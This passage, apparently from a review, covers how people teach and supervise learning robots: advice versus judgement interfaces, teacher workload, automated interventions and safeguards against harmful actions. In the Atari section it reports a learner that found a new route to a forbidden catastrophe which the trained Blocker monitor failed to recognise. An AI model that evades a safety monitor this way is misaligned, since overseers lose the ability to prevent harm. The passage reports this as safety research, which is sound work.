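The students probably knew which actions were right, but Bignold and colleagues suspect that the judgements arrived a step late and were applied to the wrong action. An untrained car changes its action often, so a late "wrong" may be applied to an action that was right. Late advice does less harm in this task, because the best action is usually the same from one step to the next. The advice was least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation. In a task like Sophie's Kitchen, where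 most steps need a different action, late advice would be wrong more often. Sophie also waits for an answer, which would help both kinds of teacher.

Both groups were about equally satisfied with the time they spent. Before starting, the students assigned to judge rated their understanding of the task slightly higher, so judging may be easier to explain. However, each person gave only about nine inputs on average, too few to show how tiring either job would become.

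### Less frustration with the same amount of input

A learner that follows advice at once may be less frustrating to teach, even if the teacher is just as busy. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2018) builds on this idea. When the teacher says "right", the learner immediately moves right and keeps going for a set number of steps, like a pushed ball. It also stores the advice for every state it passes through and follows that advice whenever it returns to one of them. New advice replaces old advice, so the teacher can correct a mistake by speaking again.

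In simulation, making each piece of advice last five steps greatly reduced the number of inputs. The learner had to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. Saying "down" and "right" once each, instead of five times each, was enough for the learner to complete a ten-step route in every attempt. Four words were enough for a 12-step route that kept away from the radiation.

Krening and Feigh asked 24 people, none of them experts in machine learning, to train two learners by voice. One used Newtonian Action Advice, and the other used the policy-shaping method of Griffith and colleagues, which learns from praise and criticism. People found the first learner less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. Training it took less time on average, but the amount of input did not differ significantly. The teachers therefore gave it input at least as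 quickly and were still less frustrated, so frustration probably depended more on how the learner responded than on how much they had to say.

The comparison has a weakness, because some of the frustration may have come from misunderstood remarks rather than from judging. The advice consisted of four words, which software can recognise fairly easily. People could criticise in any words they liked, and a program trained on film reviews had to decide whether each remark was positive or negative. Krening and Feigh also observed that people became more frustrated when a learner followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to ignore them. Cruz and colleagues found that robots should sometimes disregard an unreliable adviser, but doing so may annoy the person giving the advice.

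### Suggesting, rejecting and judging on a real robot

Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, compared combinations of teaching signals on a real robot arm. Their 20 participants, 11 of whom had never interacted with a robot, taught it to mix lemon juice and sugar for a cocktail. The robot had seven actions and showed the one it planned next on a touchscreen. Each participant used two interfaces. With the first, they had ten seconds to reject the action or choose another. With the second, they had five seconds to reject it and, after the robot had acted, ten seconds to judge the action good or bad.

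| | Suggest or reject | Reject, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for ten attempts at the cocktail | 1,041 s | 1,668 s |
| Median time for 20 attempts at a sorting task | 802 s | 1,341 s |
| People who communicated best this way (cocktail) | 18 | 2 |
| People who would choose it alone in future (cocktail) | 11 | 2 |

All 20 people finished both tasks faster with suggestions than with judgements, but the robot learned the cocktail task in about the same number of attempts. It reached 80% of the maximum reward after a median of 5 attempts with suggestions and 5.5 with judgements. Without a teacher, it needed 111 attempts.

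Part of the saving came from the screen design, because the second interface had two waiting periods for each action. But people also made the second interface slower by using it to give commands. Most of them rejected one plan after another until the robot proposed the action they wanted, and then praised it, instead of letting the robot try an action and then judging it. Some became bored or distracted. One person gave bad marks to correct actions because the robot had not proposed them first, and that robot learned poorly. Others judged how well the robot had gripped an object when they were supposed to judge its choice of action.

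A few people found judging easier, and one wrote that it required less active thinking. Six of the 20 wanted both interfaces combined. Koert and colleagues used their own questionnaire, which covered control and communication but not workload.

### Does feedback fade?

These studies contain little evidence for designers' common assumption that teachers get tired and stop responding. In the original study of Sophie's Kitchen, people gave more rewards per action as training went on. Bignold's students were most likely to help in the states that the car reaches once it drives well. Koert's participants did give less advice as the sorting task went on. The median number of times they advised the robot on its choice of box fell from 29 in the first round to 21 in the second, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They had good reason to advise less, since the robot was supposed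 to sort objects by weight and they could see only the colours.

All of these sessions were short, and several let people stop when they liked, which hides fatigue because tired teachers leave. It is still unknown whether fatigue makes teachers give less feedback over a working day. Counting inputs cannot settle this, because teachers can also praise less when they are satisfied, an assumption built into COACH.

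### Spending a limited amount of advice

One remedy is to give the teacher a budget, such as 100 pieces of advice, to use where it helps most. Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor studied this in 2013 with software teachers. Koert and colleagues list the strategies Torrey and Taylor compared, including advising early, advising in important states and correcting mistakes. Torrey and Taylor call a state important if its best action has a much higher value than its worst. For example, a state is important if one action finishes the cake and another ruins it, but not if every action can easily be undone.

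These strategies save inputs, but they differ in watching time. Suppose each action takes ten seconds, one state in ten is important, and the teacher can give 100 inputs. A teacher who responds to the first 100 actions finishes in about 17 minutes. A teacher who waits for important states has to watch about 1,000 actions, which takes about 2.8 hours. Correcting only mistakes takes even longer as the robot improves, because mistakes become rarer. Watching is no burden for a software teacher, so results from software teachers may favour strategies that take too much of a person's time.

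Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared early, evenly spread and late advice in a small version of Pac-Man. Early advice worked best by a wide margin. Their design exaggerates the difference, though, because the weight of the teacher's input started at 1 and fell steadily to zero over 30,000 games. By game 27,000, advice had only a tenth of the starting weight, so late advice had little chance of working well. Early advice is still the sensible choice for a human teacher, because it is the only one of these strategies that lets the teacher leave before training ends.

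The same experiments show that the number of inputs is a poor measure of the teacher's workload. Ten volunteers gave input on only about 1% of steps, but each run took 1 to 1.5 hours, and each volunteer completed five. To relieve the time pressure, Yu and colleagues let the volunteers press a key to slow the game to a speed they could follow, and let the computer repeat their last input until they changed it.

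### Advice that the robot keeps

Several methods store advice and use it again so that the teacher doesn't have to repeat it. Newtonian Action Advice does this for each state separately. Nguyen and colleagues grouped similar states to extend the idea to robots that rarely see exactly the same state twice. When the robot enters a group for which it has earlier advice, it follows that advice with a probability that starts at 80% and declines over time.

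Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to balance a pole. Their software adviser, like Bignold's students, gave advice on 47% of steps and was right 95% of the time. The cart learned about 100 attempts sooner when it kept the advice. But the adviser gave about 41,000 inputs over 500 attempts whether or not the cart kept them, because the researchers held the rate constant. At roughly 82 inputs per attempt, stopping 100 attempts earlier would save about 8,200 inputs, or a fifth. That saving is a projection, and the remaining 33,000 inputs would still be far too many for a person.

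Stored advice also spreads mistakes. With an adviser that was right only 47% of the time, the cart learned worse than it did alone, whether or not it kept the advice. Just three groups covered every possible position and speed of the cart and pole, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that keeping advice for longer with so few groups could lead to many wrong actions.

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, reduce the teacher's load by making each instruction cover more steps. The learner first practises following simple instructions, such as a direction, then broader ones, such as a point to aim for or "open the blue door". A teacher can then guide it through a new task with a few broad instructions, and it learns to do the task without them. In simulated puzzles, mazes and walking tasks, this took a twentieth of the human supervision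 that ordinary reinforcement learning needed. The teacher can also avoid the time pressure of watching live by adding advice at several points in a finished attempt, from which the software works out what the learner should have done at each step. However, the teacher still has to review new attempts repeatedly.

### Letting the robot ask

A robot that asks for help could in principle free the teacher between questions. In Chernova and Veloso's driving simulator, better rules for when to ask halved the number of demonstrations. But answering questions also adds to the teacher's load. Bignold and colleagues describe research by Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz in which a constant stream of questions left teachers bored and frustrated. Some said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching.

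Interruptions reduce the saving in the earlier 60-minute run. Suppose the 15 minutes of control consist of 150 takeovers of six seconds each. If the robot stops and calls each time, and the teacher needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation, the calls add 25 minutes of waiting and the session lasts 85 minutes. The teacher is free for 45 of them, in pieces averaging 18 seconds. Asking helps much more when the robot needs a few long periods of help than when it needs many short ones, and it works only if the robot can stop safely.

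A robot can also question the teacher's advice, but an objection without a reason gives the teacher a harder decision than the original one. In Koert and colleagues' sorting task, the robot began to object after seven attempts if a person's choice contradicted its own experience. Only 8 of the 20 people accepted all of its objections, although their own guesses about the boxes were worthless, and six rejected more than 60% of the objections. One person felt that the robot was forcing its opinion on them, while another called it a real team. People wanted reasons for the objections, and some wanted to know whether the robot could sense weight or colour.

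### Handing the takeovers to software

The most direct way to reduce takeovers is to automate them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, published such a system in June 2026. It works alongside HIL-SERL and replaces many of the operator's interventions in three steps:

1. A neural network estimates how close the robot is to completing the task, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The software adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, and multiplies the total by the distance still to go.
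3. If this risk is too high, the software looks up a similar situation in which the robot later recovered, and a second policy steers towards the state it recovered to.

Suppose the expected progress is 0.02 per step and the robot makes none for ten steps. Ignoring the lower weight on older steps, the shortfall is 0.2. The risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 when estimated progress is 0.4, but 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 when it is 0.9, so a short pause near the end is less likely to trigger a recovery.

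On five tasks with a real arm, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone to 14.6%, which is the reported 57% reduction in human interventions. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test attempts per method, this difference could be due to chance. The recovery policy also learned from earlier human takeovers, and the 14.6% does not include the work of recording them.

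In October, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed with *UniIntervene++*, a version that learns when to help while the robot trains. A scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a program of ready-made movements for the task. Help carries a small penalty, so the scheduler uses it only where the benefit outweighs the penalty. From time to time the robot has to work alone, so that the scheduler can detect whether the robot's own policy has improved.

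| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL, guided by one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene no longer succeeded more often than HIL-SERL here, but it still needed much less human control. Takeover rates also depend on the operator and the set-up. For wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL's rate was 30.5% in the first paper and 63.1% in the second, although both papers come from the same university and use the same model of arm. Percentage reductions from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but a fall from 54% to below 1% is too large to dismiss.

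Neither paper lists watching time or workload among its measures. The longest training run with UniIntervene++, for moving a ring, took 131 minutes, and people controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But people could still override the policy for safety, and they did so mostly early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. If someone had to stand by throughout, the run still took up 131 minutes of that person's time. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a teacher could leave once the risky early stage is over, but a teacher might be able to, and that would save far more time than the fall from 19% to 1% does.

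Some of the work also moves from the operator to whoever prepares the task. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, software controlled the arm for more than half of all training steps. When they removed the programmed movements, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tried this.

### Language models as teachers

UniIntervene already uses a language model for part of the teacher's job. It estimates progress from the camera image, the written instruction and the robot's planned action, using a version of Qwen-VL, a model that processes images and text together. Deng and colleagues first had to train the model on successful and failed attempts, so it did not rely on general knowledge alone. In Su and colleagues' experiments, coding agents did a different part of the job, writing programs that check for success and reset the objects.

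A software teacher does not get bored, so strategies that require constant watching become practical, and the robot can ask as many questions as it needs. A language model could also give broad instructions like those in the experiments of Watkins and colleagues, such as "open the blue door". But accuracy limits how useful such a teacher is. In the cleaning task of Cruz and colleagues, advice that was 80% correct brought almost no benefit. People may also have to check the software's judgments, as they did when the camera could not tell an inserted earbud from one lying on the case. Neither UniIntervene nor the coding agents show how well a language model would teach with no person available to step in.

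### When judging is lighter, and when control is

Telling a robot which action to take is usually less work than rating its actions, provided the teacher knows what the robot should do and can pick the action by name. Studies by Bignold, Krening and Koert, all with beginners as teachers, suggest this. But the teachers in these studies had between two and seven actions to choose from. Finding the right command among hundreds could take longer than pressing "good" or "bad".

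Judging is less work for the teacher when they can recognise a good result but can't describe or perform it, as with the ball-in-a-cup movements that people rated with stars. It works best when the robot finishes an attempt and waits, because then the robot can't apply the judgement to the wrong action. It works poorly with a fast robot unless the learning method accounts for the delay in the teacher's feedback, as TAMER and COACH do. Judging should also become easier once the robot is mostly right.

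Steering a robot arm during takeovers is harder work for the teacher than either, because it combines constant watching with time pressure and manual skill. For a short task that the robot will repeat many times, an hour or two of steering may still be less work in total than a long series of judgements. A beginner with a household robot would probably do better with named actions, a button to reject a plan, and enough time to answer.

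## Preventing harmful actions early in learning

When a robot can hurt someone or break something, a teacher has to intervene in time, especially early in learning. A robot that learns from scratch initially has no preference for safe actions over harmful ones. If one of seven possible actions is harmful and the robot chooses at random, it has a 79% chance of taking that action at least once in ten tries.

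Some training procedures deliberately begin with random actions. In the experiment by Moreira and colleagues, the simulated arm took 900 random actions to gather its first data before anyone advised it. If 5% of such actions were harmful, a real arm would do harm 45 times during this phase.

Punishment comes too late to prevent a robot's first harmful actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a robot without prior knowledge learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying it or a similar one.

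### Which failures matter

Some failures only require a restart. When Sophie puts the eggs in the oven, the game begins again, and every failure that Senft and colleagues counted in their 2017 comparison also led only to a restart. A physical robot, however, can destroy itself, break other people's belongings or injure someone. VentureBeat's *researchers propose safe reinforcement learning algorithm for dangerous scenarios* gives the example of a drone that crashes while learning to fly fast.

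Saunders and colleagues distinguish poor actions from catastrophic ones, which the person in charge considers unacceptable even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even on its first day. Counting failures hides this difference, because three broken robot arms are worse than nine restarts but count as fewer failures.

### Safeguards before, during and after an action

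| Safeguard | When it acts | What it depends on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on force, speed and workspace | At all times | An engineer who can state the danger as a number in advance | Harmful actions within the limits |
| Approval of proposed actions | Before the action | A robot that can wait, and a teacher who checks every proposal | Dangers the teacher overlooks |
| Takeover | During the action | A teacher who reacts in time | Sudden harm |
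| Punishment | After the action | A robot that survives the mistake and remembers it | The first harm of each kind |

Fixed limits need no human attention during training. The control software caps the arm's force and speed and keeps it within a set region. Halving the arm's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A speed limit also lets the teacher take over before the arm has moved far. If a teacher needs one second to react, the robot's hand travels half a metre at 50 centimetres a second, but only 10 centimetres at 10 centimetres a second.

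Limits also restrict what the robot can learn. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) note that researchers typically tested HIL-SERL and its predecessor with limited wrist rotation and nearly flat hand movements. This made training safer and faster, but a robot needs to tilt its wrist to pour from a jug. Limits on force and speed also don't prevent many kinds of harm. A robot arm can put the wrong thing in the oven while moving slowly and gently, and a robot tutor can upset a child at any speed.

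A teacher can also combine approval in advance with punishment. In *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues proposed a version of SPARC in which the robot receives a reward of −1 when the teacher cancels its suggestion. They expect a robot under SPARC to behave well from the beginning, and a robot that learns only from feedback to behave poorly at first because its teacher cannot prevent mistakes. They illustrate this with a sketch of expected performance, not with measurements.

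### How many harmful actions get past the teacher

Suppose a robot proposes 200 actions, 5% of them are harmful, and the teacher stops 95% of the harmful ones. On average the robot proposes 10 harmful actions and carries out 0.5. Each proposal has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of ending in harm, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^200 ≈ 0.39

This teacher catches 19 of every 20 harmful actions and still has a 39% chance of letting at least one through. The risk rises quickly as attention falls:

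| Share of harmful proposals the teacher stops | Harmful actions carried out, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 80% | 2 | 87% |
| 50% | 5 | 99% |

The teacher may well pay less attention as the robot improves, because they see fewer mistakes. Suppose 8% of the robot's first 100 proposals are harmful and the teacher stops 99% of those, while 2% of the next 100 are harmful and the teacher stops 80%. On average, the robot then takes 0.08 harmful actions in the first period and 0.4 in the second, five times as many, even though it makes a quarter as many harmful proposals.

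The calculation treats each miss as independent. A teacher who answers the phone misses everything for a minute, so real misses probably come in clusters. For the same average number of harmful actions, clustering makes both sessions with none and sessions with several more likely.

Several safeguards together can prevent much more harm than one. Suppose the robot starts from a policy that proposes harmful actions only 1% of the time, and fixed limits block half of those. In 200 proposals, an average of one harmful action reaches the teacher, who stops 95% of such actions. The chance of any harm drops from 39% to about 5%. This assumes that the teacher catches the remaining harmful actions as reliably as the others, but the remaining ones may be the hardest to spot.

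### Training software to block harmful actions

Because a person cannot watch a robot forever, Saunders and colleagues tried in 2017 to train software to do the watching, using programs that learned to play Atari video games. Nothing in these games is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each to forbid as a catastrophe. In Pong, the player's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, a bird chased by a coyote must not die on the first level. A learning program without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

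The method had three stages:

1. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the learner chose a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it. The learner received a penalty, and a safe action took the place of the blocked one.
2. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions. The researchers adjusted it to block too much rather than too little.
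3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped a program that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means about 100 deaths per million frames. Deaths were hard to prevent because dying at the right moment let the learner repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the learner discovered that it could wait for the coyote in the top right corner, which the Blocker failed to recognise as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting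 mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate to a twentieth. A learner that is rewarded for a harmful action will keep finding new ways to do it, which is why the danger here came late in training.

Saunders and colleagues also tested punishment without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the learner could earn in a game. There were far fewer catastrophes than without oversight, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because the learner forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone. Once it avoided the zone, it no longer saw examples of what happened there, and further training weakened its earlier learning. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. With a Blocker in place, the learner still attempted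 a catastrophe about once every 80 games. These attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both further learning and random choice. It is therefore risky to remove a safeguard from a robot that is still learning just because it has behaved well for a while.

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The figure is low because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes often. Once the Pong learner had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. Training the Blocker therefore takes more human time when the learner is safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many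 different rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year of human time.

They also chose only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment. This excludes cases such as a car going too fast on ice, where the person has to intervene much earlier.

### Teaching a robot while it works with children

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested SPARC where the robot's mistakes would affect children. A Nao robot helped pupils aged 8 to 10 play a touchscreen game about food webs, in which they had to keep ten animals alive by feeding them. The robot could encourage or congratulate the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to something on the screen or move an animal closer to its food. Because these actions could involve different animals and objects, the robot had 655 possible actions in total. It chose among them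 using 210 measurements of the game and recent events.

Senft and colleagues ruled out random exploration because the robot had to behave acceptably from the first minute. The robot could not make its mistakes in simulation instead, because no simulator reproduces human behaviour well enough. They also argue that when a person loses trust in a robot, the relationship often cannot be repaired. Random exploration would also have been too slow. The robot carried out about 1,200 actions while learning, so it could have tried each of the 655 available actions fewer than two times on average, too few to learn which situations each one suits.

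The 75 children came from two primary schools in Plymouth, England, and formed three groups of 25:

- **Passive robot:** it explained the game and then gave no help.
- **Supervised robot:** it learned from a teacher during the sessions.
- **Autonomous robot:** it used the policy from the supervised sessions, and nobody checked its actions.

One psychology doctoral student used a tablet to teach the robot throughout. She did not know how the learning algorithm worked or what the researchers hoped to find, though she later became a co-author. The robot began with no knowledge, so she chose its actions until it started suggesting actions for her to check.

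A log of the session with the 23rd child shows how this worked. After about seven seconds, the robot suggested congratulating the child, and a second later the teacher told it to wait. When it later suggested congratulations again, she had it move the mouse towards some wheat instead. Within a few seconds, the child was feeding wheat to the mouse.

After just over three hours of teaching, the robot could work alone. It timed each kind of action much as the teacher had, but used some kinds at different rates. Children in the supervised and autonomous groups discovered more correct animal-food pairs than children with the passive robot. All three groups improved about equally on the knowledge tests, so the robot's help had no measurable effect on what the children learned. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-written policy might have done just as well.

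They conclude that checking every action kept the robot's behaviour safe and useful from the start. They report the robot's actions, the children's play and the test scores, but not how many unsuitable actions got past the teacher. Her diary suggests that the checking was difficult. In the third session she wrote that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions", because the robot made suggestions faster than she could judge them. Cancelling everything protects the child but also rejects good suggestions. If an overloaded teacher did nothing instead, every suggestion would be approved.

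By the later sessions she trusted the robot more and sometimes typed notes on a laptop while keeping an eye on the tablet. Senft and colleagues treat this as a sign that her work had become easier. It also suggests that her attention was divided, which in the calculation above can outweigh the robot's improvement. The robot still needed checking, since she rejected about as many of its suggestions in the sessions with the last children as in those with the first.

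### Starting from demonstrated behaviour

Many current systems skip the random stage by training the first policy on demonstrations. Lei and colleagues consider learning from scratch on a physical robot too expensive and unsafe for long tasks such as folding boxes and juicing oranges. Their method, RL-100, has three stages, with these average figures per task:

1. The robot learns to copy about 115 demonstrations, which take 1.8 hours to record.
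2. The robot practises for 6.5 hours in several rounds. Between rounds, the computer improves the policy using the recordings. It tests each change in a learned model of the task, and accepts the change only if the predicted result is at least 5% better.
3. The robot practises for another 5.6 hours with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the policy from its latest attempts.

Policies that only copied demonstrations succeeded in 68% of attempts on average. The success rate rose to 92% after the second stage, so the robots were failing only about one attempt in twelve when the third stage, ordinary reinforcement learning, began. This stage had the least protection against a bad update. After it, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts. A person also supervised the attempts and could end one early for safety.

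Demonstrations reduce early harm but don't rule it out. A robot that succeeds 68% of the time still fails in about a third of its first practice attempts. Saunders and colleagues warn that any difference between the copied policy and the person can lead to an unsafe action, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce new ones. The demonstrations can also be dangerous. In one of the juicing tasks, they contained sudden jumps in the arm's position, and a faster version of the policy exaggerated them, so Lei and colleagues decided not to test that version on the task.

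### Seeing the mistake before it happens

A teacher who relies on takeovers usually sees a mistake only once it has begun. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, give the teacher a headset that shows the robot's planned path above the table. The preview covers the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and a new plan replaces it every half second. If the path leads somewhere wrong, the teacher can take over before the robot gets there. A warning of 1.5 seconds is just enough for a teacher who needs one second to react, if the error appears in the plan that early.

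While the teacher is in control, the robot keeps planning what it would have done. The system pairs each of these rejected plans with the movement the robot made under the teacher's control. It then trains the policy to favour the teacher's movement, so the robot can learn from a mistake without carrying it out.

Jiang and colleagues compared early corrections made with the headset and later ones made without it. They also compared this preference training with copying the corrections. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts, after five practice runs with corrections for each task.

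| Task | Copying, later corrections | Copying, early corrections | Preferences, later corrections | Preferences, early corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Cook a carrot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

Early corrections made little difference on average when the robot copied them (40% against 37%), but they made a large difference with preference training (54% against 31%). Robots that had learned from late corrections often made rescue movements when nothing was wrong, and robots that had learned from early corrections did so about a tenth as often.

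Predictive Preference Learning (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) had already used previews in simulated driving and manipulation. According to Jiang and colleagues, it also applies the teacher's preference to the situations the robot was about to enter. If the teacher steers a car away from a kerb, for example, the car can learn to prefer that steering along the whole predicted path to the kerb.

The success rates after training do not show how many accidents a preview prevents during training. For example, in Chernova and Veloso's driving simulator, the two best versions of their method both ended with no collisions, although one had caused 90 more than the other while learning.

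### Does a protected robot learn to recover?

Some researchers argue that robots need to fail. In September 2026, the touch-sensor company Tashan Technology and a team led by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, opened a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing. Zhang (2026) reports in *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* that when a robot there walks into a wall, it records the collision and adjusts its next attempt. Moreira and colleagues warn that a learner given too much advice never discovers the alternatives. A robot whose teacher has always rescued it may not know how to recover from a slip on its own.

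One reply is to prevent only lasting harm. A robot can learn from walking into a wall if both can withstand the collision, though Sutton says that this kind of learning requires specially designed robots and surroundings. In the Atari experiments, the learners were free to make any mistake except the forbidden one, and they appeared to improve faster than learners that received only punishment. However the robot and its surroundings are designed, it is not acceptable for the robot to learn by injuring a child.

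Teachers can also teach recovery on purpose. To show a robot what to do about a dropped spoon, a person can put the spoon on the floor and start the demonstration there. Jiang and colleagues found some support for including examples of recovery. Robots that copied a mixture of early and later corrections succeeded more often on all four tasks than robots that copied only one kind. With preference training, however, the same mixture gave the worst results on every task, with success rates between 0% and 20%.

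A third possibility is to withdraw help gradually. Lin and colleagues adjust how long their robot has to work alone at a time. A period alone counts as a success if the robot makes enough progress and stays close to a demonstrated path, or finishes the task. The periods become longer after several successes in a row and shorter if the robot strays too far or a person has to stop it for safety.

RL-100 provides evidence that a robot can start from demonstrations and still learn to handle interference. When people pulled at a towel, turned a nut the wrong way or pushed a box during a task, the trained robots succeeded in 96% of attempts on average. They had each practised about 1,000 times per task and were allowed to fail, so this does not show that a robot could learn this without failing.

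If a harm must never happen, the robot does not need to practise recovering from it, and the safeguard can stay in place after training. Saunders and colleagues designed their Blocker to work this way. It sometimes blocks safe actions, but it continues to protect against a catastrophe after the learner has forgotten to avoid it.
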